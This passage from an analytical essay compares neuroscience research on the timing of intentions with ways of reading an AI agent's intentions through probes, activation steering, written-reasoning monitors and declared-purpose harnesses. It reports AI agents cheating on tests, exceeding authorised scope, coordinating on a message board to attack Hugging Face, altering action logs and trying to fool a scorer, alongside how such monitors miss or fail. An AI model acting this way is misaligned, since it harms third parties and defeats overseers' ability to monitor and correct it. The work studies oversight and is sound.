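Here *I* is a steady input from the instruction to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *c* is the strength of the noise, and *ξ* is a new random number at each step. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential*, Schurger (2018) later tried noise whose successive values resemble each other, as they do in real brain activity.

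A coin-tossing game shows why this produces a ramp. A player starts at zero, goes up one for heads and down one for tails, and presses a button on first reaching three. If we line up many games at the press and average them, the average rises towards the press because the last two tosses must be heads. But the player made no decision when the rise began. In many other games the score climbed to two and fell back, and an average of the moments before presses leaves those out. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, on this account, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the action. That is close to when people say they decided.

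The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI agent. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand cases in which an agent deleted something, applies a probe to the twenty turns before each deletion, and finds that the probe's score rises steadily. The agent may have been working towards the deletion throughout those turns. Or its chance of deleting something may have fluctuated, and the researcher selected the cases in which it ended high. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher also needs the runs in which the score rose and the agent deleted nothing.

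If the readiness potential comes from noise, it should be absent when people have reasons for their choice. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction on 18 people, who saw the names of two charities and pressed a key for one of them. In some blocks of trials, the chosen charity would receive $1,000. In others, each would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. People took 2.3 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 1.0 when it didn't, and their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when it didn't matter.

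Maoz and colleagues found the readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. Their first analysis did not rule out a small one before deliberate choices. A second analysis, which measured the change from just before the final half second, gave moderate evidence that there was none. Of the 18 participants, 14 had a significant downward slope in voltage before arbitrary choices and 5 had one before deliberate choices.

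*To jump or not to jump* reports a readiness potential outside the laboratory, before 192-metre bungee jumps, much like the one before 1-metre jumps. This result may fit the noise account fairly well, although it seems to contradict it because jumping from that height is a serious decision. Someone standing on the edge has probably already decided whether to jump and has only to pick a moment, which is an arbitrary choice.

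The students in Libet's experiment were in a similar position. They had agreed to move before each trial began, so in Bratman's terms they already had a future-directed intention. They timed something else, which Libet and colleagues variously described to them as an urge, an intention, a decision and a "wanting". In a 2023 review of what "the intention to move" means, Triggiani and colleagues, including Maoz, concluded that intention has many aspects and that it is still unclear when a conscious intention occurs. Since forty years of work on a finger movement have not settled the question, we should be less hopeful about timing an AI agent's intention to delete a folder.

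### Brains and networks as objects of study

In many ways a neural network is easier to study than a brain. The electrodes in the epilepsy study picked up about 85 neurons per patient, out of tens of billions, in places that doctors had chosen for medical reasons. A developer can record every activation in a language model at every step. They can also copy the agent, its files and its conversation at any moment and rerun it from there. This lets them repeat the same decision 40 times, whereas Libet and colleagues had to average 40 different movements by a student whose mood and attention kept changing.

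Repetition gives a direct way to follow a decision over time. Suppose a developer saves a copy of the agent with the full disk after each of its first four turns, runs each copy 100 times, and counts how often it goes on to delete "old_runs":

- after turn 1: 20 of 100 runs
- after turn 2: 22
- after turn 3: 91
- after turn 4: 97

These invented counts would show that something in the third turn made the agent's choice nearly certain. Researchers could also use them as a standard for judging probes, which in some experiments predict a model's decision before the model has written it. But the agent may not have formed an intention in turn 3. It may only have received the list of folders, which any agent would read as a reason to delete the largest, and that would make its choice predictable before it had made one.

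The developer could look for commitment by adapting the Berlin game, inserting a new fact at a different turn in each copy, such as a note saying that the measurements in the folder exist nowhere else. The last turn at which the note changes the agent's course is the point of no return for its plan. Stopping the action itself is easier than with a person, because the harness can hold a finished delete command indefinitely. This helps less when the harm builds up over many calls. For example, a pause before the last command comes too late if the agent already removed the backup in turn 2.

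Silent trials also carry over. If a monitor blocks every action it flags, nobody can check its accuracy, because nobody sees what the agent would have done. The developer can let a copy of the agent continue in a sealed environment and see whether the alarm was justified. The Berlin group needed separate silent trials and a second brain signal to get an approximate answer to the same question.

Whether a choice is arbitrary or deliberate is also easier to establish for a model. If two folders would serve equally well and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, a random draw decides between them after the model has finished its computation for that token. Its earlier activations therefore can't be used to predict the folder more than half the time, although they might show with near certainty that it was about to delete something. If the agent picks "old_runs" because of the logs it contains,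 the preference should survive repeated runs and changes in the folders' sizes. The charity experiment suggests that a probe trained on choices that don't matter to the agent's task may track something that is absent when the agent has a reason. Overseers most need to predict the choices the agent makes for a reason.

Other parts of the method have no good counterpart in AI. The human experiments use a person's own report to fix the moment of decision. The report is inaccurate, but it refers to an experience the person had at the time. If someone asks a model afterwards when it decided, the model computes an answer from the conversation so far, and there is no settled way to tell whether that answer records an earlier event or is a plausible reconstruction. A long task also has no single moment of action to count back from. A muscle becomes active at a definite time, but an agent that spends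 sixty calls reorganising a disk may settle on the goal in one call, the method in another and the folder in a third. Researchers can count back from any single call, but which one they choose partly determines what they will find.

AI researchers' greatest advantage is in altering the network they study. They can change its activity and see whether the decision changes too. Fried and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether the changes they recorded in the brain played any part in causing the urge to move.

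### A workspace in a language model?

Neuroscientists have closely examined one comparison between brains and language models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of the global neuronal workspace. It holds that specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared network that makes it available to all those circuits. A person can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it. In 2026 Anthropic described something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a set of internal representations called the J-space. It found them with the Jacobian lens, a method for identifying the words a model is disposed to say later.

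Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard the finding as a landmark. They see several similarities:

- The model can report what is in the J-space, which is also how researchers establish that a person is conscious of something.
- The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents, and many other parts of the network read from it and write to it.
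- The model needs it for flexible reasoning but not for routine work, such as continuing a text in the language in which it began.

The methods may have the same weakness in AI as in humans. People often give false accounts of their own mental processes, and one model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match the method it had used. So the workspace of a brain or a model might not contain the real cause of an action.

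The differences between the human workspace and Claude's J-space are just as relevant to the search for intentions. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and more or less completely, which the theory calls ignition. Dehaene and Naccache say that this "remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude, although subsequent analyses found that ambiguous evidence does turn into one clear interpretation in the later layers. The J-space first seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, but further analysis reduced this to around six coherent ideas, compared with three or four items in human working memory. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, but the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so a researcher can't find it by recording from a particular place.

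Another difference is that loops of activity keep a thought going in a brain, even at rest, while a transformer passes its input through its layers once for each token and is otherwise idle. Dehaene and Naccache note that the succession of layers, and the return of each new token as input, partly make up for this. Claude also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its conversations, so they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

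The commentary is informed but not entirely detached. Anthropic invited it and published it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and the results appear to support Dehaene and Naccache's own theory. Still, besides approving of the work, they proposed tests that psychologists use on people, and Anthropic ran versions of some of them.

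One experiment bears directly on intention. A model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. When researchers removed the representation of France from later layers, the model became less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the word about five times as often. So the model used the same concept at one stage to produce the word and at another to hold it back. A monitor that detected only "France" in the earlier layers could not have told whether the model was about to say the word or avoid it. Similarly, a monitor might detect "delete" in an agent that is avoiding deleting anything.

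This intention, if it is one, lasts for a single word. Researchers might look for a longer-lasting intention in a brain's persistent activity, but a network may have to rebuild such an intention from the preceding text for every token.

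## Does an agent's written reasoning state what it intends?

A model would have to rebuild an intention from text that includes its own written reasoning. This reasoning is the easiest place to look for an agent's purposes because it is in ordinary language. The agent with the full disk might write that it wants its old logs gone. An overseer who plans to rely on such statements needs to know when models have to write their reasons down and how often they leave them out.

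### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can use a late result in its early layers only by writing a token and taking it back in as input. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of an argument takes up 10 of them. It can then take six steps, each building on the last, before it has to write something. A plan with 30 such steps needs at least five passes through the layers, so at least four intermediate results must go through the text. (The numbers are invented, and real models don't divide their work so neatly.)

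In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations propose overseeing models by monitoring their written reasoning. They argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use this reasoning as working memory, and that people can normally understand it because models learned to write from human text. An automated monitor could read the reasoning and flag an intention to misbehave, and developers could then block the action or examine it more closely.

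Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to. An agent that wanted to copy itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing would probably need a long plan, and some of that plan should appear in its written reasoning. Deleting a folder to get rid of some logs takes hardly any reasoning, so the agent could do it without mentioning the logs, and an overseer would have to rely on the model's tendency to write down what it intends.

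Even on a hard task, an agent's written reasoning may leave out anything incriminating, so harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent is harmless. But if an agent writes that it is going to sabotage a test, there is good reason to stop it.

The position paper calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile. New designs could let models reason at length in their activations instead of in words, and a model with information about the monitor might write reasoning that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that some kinds of training can also make reasoning less revealing. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure how much their models' reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

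### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it gives the considerations that produced the answer or action. Researchers can't observe these considerations directly, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a model multiple-choice questions, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

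Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 40 of those cases, a disclosure rate of 20 percent. Models also change their answers by chance, so a careful tester repeats the questions without the hint. If the model still switches to the same options 20 times, the hint caused only about 180 of the 200 switches, and the disclosure rate is closer to 22 percent.

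Anthropic published a well-known test of this kind in 2025. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the European policy think tank cep, reports that disclosure rates were mostly below 20 percent. The models tested are now well out of date, but the result still shows that a fluent and sensible explanation can omit what decided the outcome.

The result's implications for an agent with a harmful plan are less clear. Using a hint takes a model almost no work, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. Korbak and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests for not separating this case from one where the model must reason in writing, and for using mostly simple questions. A model that fails to mention an expert's remark four times out of five might still have to write out most of a two-day plan.

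Some experiments with probes suggest that a model's activations already contain its choice before it starts to write its reasoning. If so, the reasoning may be partly a justification of that choice.

### What a monitor can learn from the text

Unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor predict what an agent will do. Suppose the disk agent writes that it will delete "old_runs" because the folder is large, when its real reason is the logs. A monitor could still predict the deletion. Researchers now measure *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can predict what a model does from what it writes, separately from faithfulness.

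*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six monitorability tests, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in 2025, to 12 models. In each test, a monitor reads the reasoning and some facts about the task, but not the final answer, and predicts a property of the model's behaviour. Four of the tests add an influence: a hint, an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, stored information about the user, or a suggestion that favours a bad moral judgment. The researchers run the questions with and without the influence to see what it changes, then check whether the monitor can find signs of it in the reasoning.

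A monitor that scores well when it reads an agent's reasoning might have scored as well without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore includes, among five conditions for successful monitoring, that the reasoning must add something to what a monitor learns from actions alone. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs from the actions alone, and 85 when it can also read the reasoning. If the figures for the next model are 80 and 85, the monitor still catches 85 runs with the reasoning, but the reasoning's contribution has fallen from 25 runs to 5.

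The size of that gap probably depends on what the overseer wants to know. Judging by OpenAI's replay of old ChatGPT conversations, the gap may be small for common misbehaviour in chats, but it is probably larger for questions about an agent's purpose.

Monitoring written reasoning seems to reveal less about the newest models' intentions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought (CoT) is substantially less effective than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing anything, and it has more control over what it writes. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." OpenAI still relies mainly on CoT monitoring. An overseer would have to search a model's activations to find whatever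 it works out without writing down.

### Asking for the reason before each command

A harness can also require an agent to answer, in effect, Anscombe's question "Why?" before each command. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built one that runs a shell command only if the model first declares what type of action it is taking and why.

The model picks the type from a list of seven. Three are for commands that only read or test: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are for setting up, making a lasting change, undoing one, and removing temporary files. The model writes the reason as free text of at least 20 characters. After running the command, the harness compares the files with their earlier state. If a command the model declared read-only has changed a file, the harness records a contradiction.

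Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. Two people read the declared reasons without knowing which model had written them, and judged that the reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90 percent). One agent declared that it was inserting a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". In three of the other five runs, the agent changed a test but only described the problem, for example "The test expecting 0 is incorrect."

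The automatic check added nothing to this total. It found contradictions in three runs, and the declared reasons had already revealed the cheating in all three. One cause is that the agents usually edited code with file tools. The harness automatically assigns a type to those edits, so the agent makes no claim that the check could contradict.

The 90 percent figure and the much lower disclosure rates for hints measure different things. A hint is a passing influence, whereas these agents were describing the main thing they were doing. They also lost nothing by admitting that they cheated, because the harness only recorded its findings. The raters judged only runs with cheating, so nobody knows how many reasons in the 351 honest runs would also have looked like admissions.

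Suppose the agent with the full disk had to use this harness. If it declared the deletion of "old_runs" as the removal of temporary files, the harness would record a contradiction, because the agent hadn't created the measurements, but only after the files were gone. The stricter of the system's two modes wouldn't prevent the deletion, since it blocks a command only when the model calls it read-only and the text suggests otherwise. If the agent declared a lasting change "to free 400 gigabytes", the harness would record no contradiction even if the agent really wanted to destroy the logs, because the check can expose a false claim about what a command does but not about its purpose.

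In *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, each agent declares in advance what it will do. An agent might declare "data analysis" while its code searches for passwords. Checking the code beforehand can't always rule this out, because no program can predict what every other program will do. AgenticOS is instead designed to block undeclared actions. It restricts the languages in which high-risk agents can be written, monitors them as they run, and requires approval for actions with outside effects. These measures may provide good security, but they aren't meant to reveal what the agent intends.

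### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It gave separate tasks to tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

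METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed study of what these agents were trying to do. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. Over six days they examined about 1,300 transcripts with the full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

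To succeed at its task, each agent had to obtain a piece of data called a flag. For many agents the task was impossible by the permitted method. They soon worked out what their flags were by another route, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. METR had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each agent:

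- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 were interested in credentials or computing infrastructure more generally.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

The belief behind the attack was false. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. It would have been very hard to infer their belief from their commands, because an observer would have seen agents with the right answers breaking into another company to look for something else. The belief appeared in their written reasoning, which explained why they attacked.

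The agents' aim isn't entirely settled, though. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Both accounts may be partly right, because METR found that many agents pursued the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, just hoping to find something useful.

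Ward and colleagues' behavioural test could have helped check the agents' stated motive. A tester could give copies of the agents the same task and convince them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the copies hand in the flag and stop, the motive the agents wrote down was probably the real one. METR couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The account of motive therefore depends mostly on what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another.

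The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A monitor that treated a moral objection as a sign of restraint would usually have been wrong. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

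The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer they imagined. Some found ways to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found altered entries in about 7 percent of its transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. (According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors use.) But the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One even wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" In those runs, the reasoning was a better guide to what had happened than parts of the action record.

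This is a problem for any system that checks an agent's declared reasons against the recorded effects of its actions. *EPISTEME* keeps its journal outside the agent's sandbox, the sealed environment in which its commands run, but some of the OpenAI agents had broken out of their sandboxes.

METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people. But an agent that wanted to hide something and kept that out of its reasoning would have looked the same as one that didn't want to hide anything.

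### Whether anyone could have read it in time

An overseer reading the agents' reasoning as they wrote it could have learned much of what METR's investigators found later. The investigators arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By METR's reconstruction, one agent was already considering asking the others for Hugging Face credentials at about 8 a.m. on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July, so the overseer would have had nearly 45 hours to intervene.

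OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly coding agents used inside the company, not research runs like these. A security tool, rather than the agents' reasoning, alerted OpenAI. The tool reported unusual account activity on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected it with the break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of test and to an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. They knew some of what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was. Knowing the agents' aims might have changed their minds,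 but only if someone had looked for those aims and told them.

OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what to look for, and it doesn't say in its report how many false alarms the monitor raises.

cep argues that false alarms are the main practical obstacle. A suspicious phrase that turns up across millions of runs is no use for finding the dangerous ones. For this particular test, the objection seems weaker. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, of which 1,200 used the message board, and a monitor flagged 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 960 correct alarms and 288 false ones, and a single correct alarm, properly investigated, could have led staff to the whole board.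 If the same monitor covered ten million ordinary runs as well, it would add 100,000 false alarms, and cep's objection would apply in full. Monitors can therefore be stricter where an agent's task gives it unusual opportunities for harm.

People could not have read all this reasoning. METR says most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At three million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to about 2.9 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a hundred working years. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These reviewers made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding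 terms, and the reviewer failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that its reviewers lied, but could not rule that out. Anyone who builds the auditor AIs that Maoz proposes will face the same difficulty.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. An hour is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes two days to develop, but too slow for many of the decisions made during it. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Then another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A monitor reading the reasoning during that pause would have reported that the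 agent was holding back, which could have stopped being true before anyone read the report.

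## Can an action be predicted from internal activity, and changed before it is taken?

An agent's activations are available to a monitor before its written reasoning is, because the model computes them as it processes the request. If they already determine what the agent will do, an overseer could predict an action before the agent has given any reason for it, and might prevent it by changing the activations.

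### Predicting a tool call before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for an early decision in one of the simplest choices an agent makes, whether to call a tool or reply in words. They used two open models that reason in writing, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B (roughly 4 and 9 billion weights), and two sets of questions. Each question in the first set, When2Call, has a request and a list of tools, which is sometimes empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. The researchers built the second set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by mixing easy tool tasks with requests that none of the available tools can meet.

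They recorded whether each model called a tool, and saved its activations at nine moments. The earliest was the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and the latest was the first token after the reasoning. For each moment, and for a sample of layers, they trained a probe by logistic regression:

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer and one moment, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability, *p*. A total of 2 becomes 0.88, for example, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The probe predicts a tool call if *p* is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the choices the model made.

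At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three of them. Their AUROC was lower about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The choice predicted at the end of the prompt matched the one predicted at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

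A high score at the end of the prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model has decided. If the list of tools is empty, a probe could correctly predict that the model won't call one just by detecting the empty list. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 0.90 score comes from detecting a decision rather than features of the prompt.

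### Pushing the choice the other way

The researchers then altered the activations to see whether the choice would change. They averaged the end-of-prompt activations for the questions on which the model called a tool (μ₊), did the same for the rest (μ₋), and took the difference as a steering direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model ran, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations *h*:

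h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a call, and a negative one pushes it away. An α of 1 would turn the average activation for a reply in words into the average for a call. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they used 10, 20 and 30 because the activations were much larger. Strengths this large probably pushed the models well outside their normal range.

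They steered each model on 100 questions per direction, none of them used in the earlier steps. The table gives the share of choices that flipped at each of the three strengths when the models reasoned in writing.

| Model and questions | Strengths | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
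| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, where the activations were of similar size, and it flipped no choices in either model. The direction that produced the flips in the table therefore has something to do with calling tools, and the flips are not just the effect of disturbing the network.

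The test is weaker evidence that the models had decided by the end of the prompt. The researchers calculated the direction from internal activity at that point, but they kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning, so they may have changed a decision that was still forming. Qwen3-4B was also harder to steer without reasoning. At the highest strength on When2Call, they induced calls in 29 percent of cases without reasoning and 62 percent with it, possibly because a longer text gives the added direction more opportunities to affect the decision.

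In one of the When2Call questions, the user typed "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it could adjust the volume but not play music, and told the user so. With α = 12, its reasoning began in almost the same way, then suggested that the user might be asking for the song and that the volume tool was the function for it. The model then wrote, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and called the tool.

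Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the differences into six categories. For calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, they judged that it had mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

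Steering meant to prevent calls led more often to hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model's reasoning raised doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, which led it to skip a call it would otherwise have made. In another case, the reasoning grew to 3.6 times its original length, full of similar doubts, but the model still made the same call.

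The researchers caused the choice by steering the model, yet the model gave a different reason for it. Their experiment therefore shows that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to the actual cause of its choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens when nobody is steering the model.

### A smaller push with a larger effect

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, flipped far more choices with a much weaker push. They wrote pairs of long coding prompts that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which the verb had this effect, and ran the model without written reasoning.

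To find where to intervene, they copied activations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. Copying the layer 24 activations from the end of a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" run made the model call the tool every time. They calculated the difference of means at this layer. Adding it once, with α = 1, induced a call on every "discuss" prompt in a separate test set, and subtracting it prevented every call on the "write" prompts.

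The same direction also worked in long sessions from a telecom benchmark, where the model had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of earlier conversation. It prevented 36.7 percent of tool calls and caused a call in 70.0 percent of the cases where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same size prevented 1.5 percent and caused none. The researchers found the same mechanism in seven models of up to 24 billion weights, although it was weaker in some.

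This is good evidence that the direction drives the choice. Steering would still be a poor safety mechanism, because it stopped just over a third of the calls, while a harness can block all of them. It is more useful for making an agent do something else than for stopping it.

Gong and colleagues also examined what the direction represents. The formatting instructions in the prompt made Qwen3-8B likely to call a tool by default, with an average probability of 0.85 for neutral requests. Verbs such as "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.004, while verbs such as "write" mostly left it unchanged. So a reading that means "about to call a tool" may indicate only that nothing has stopped the model from following its default, which is hard to call an intention.

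### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In another experiment, the model seems to have settled on its action much later. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a synthetic conversation among several people and chose at a given point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13 percent of the time.

A probe applied at the end of the prompt predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that had only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was within the margin of error. At one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and it rose to 0.976 only at the end. That final score is weaker evidence of prediction than it appears, because the model may already have written its conclusion by then, and a probe can detect what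 is already in the text.

Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The probes could evidently find an early decision when there was one, so their low score on the reasoning model is stronger evidence that it had not yet decided at that point.

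Some of the disagreement with Esakkiraja and colleagues may come from the controls. Mendi and Bent noticed that the moments for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognise the source instead of the decision, so they compared only conversations of the same kind. The early score then fell close to the text classifier's. The BFCL questions may have the same problem, since the easy tool tasks and the impossible requests come from different parts of the benchmark.

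The tasks also differ. The prompt usually makes it obvious whether a weather tool suits a question about the weather, but deciding whether a group would benefit from an interruption takes judgement. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B stayed silent at 58 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. Perhaps a model decides early when a choice is easy or familiar from training, and otherwise works it out in writing. Researchers could start to test this by running a text-only classifier on When2Call and BFCL. If it also scored above 0.90, there would be little evidence left for an early decision in those tasks.

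The decision may not always come late, even on this task. Most of Mendi and Bent's probe results come from conversations cut down to three lines. With full conversations, the activations at the end of the prompt did contain a modest amount of information about the choice that the text classifier couldn't find. A probe trained on the short versions was nearly useless on the full ones. Maoz's decoder for human movements worked on a second task without retraining, but people monitoring a model can't assume that a probe will do the same.

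The conversations contained five kinds of gap that an assistant could fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. A probe identified the right kind more often before the reasoning than after it, about half the time at the end of the prompt and about a third of the time at the end of the reasoning. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The model had apparently assessed the situation before it chose what to do. For the agent with the full disk, an overseer might similarly be able to read that the measurements have no backup before the agent decides to delete them.

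### How far ahead a plan can be read

A harness can hold back any single command, so early warning would be most useful if it revealed a series of steps that each look harmless on their own.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves through text mazes, all at once, from the model's activations. The network predicted the immediate next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5 percent of the time afterward. Random guessing among the four directions would be correct 25 percent of the time.

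Accuracy fell quickly for longer plans. From the activations before reasoning, the network predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases. Five random guesses would all be right about 0.1 percent of the time, but that baseline is too low because paths through a maze often run straight. If each move repeated the previous one with probability 0.6, someone who picked a direction at random and predicted it for all five moves would be right in 0.25 × 0.6⁴, or about 3.2 percent, of cases, without knowing anything about the model.

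Activations from after reasoning gave better predictions of moves up to four steps ahead, while those from before reasoning gave better predictions from five steps on. Reasoning seems to have replaced some of the information about the longer plan with information about the next step.

The researchers also decoded a rough map of the maze from the activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map. Some would match by luck, but such a map could help an overseer tell whether an agent is mistaken about its surroundings or pursuing something else.

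With ordinary text, too, the general subject is easier to predict than the details. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained a simple map to turn Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break into a description that another model could decode as text. In 76 percent of cases, the decoded text was in at least the same general area as the paragraph Llama then wrote, compared with 4 percent for text generated blindly. By an overall measure of similarity, the activations predicted the paragraph slightly better than its first five tokens did. But only 3 percent of the decoded texts shared details and some supporting facts with the paragraph. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of a whole document before the model had started it, they could often recover the subject but little else.

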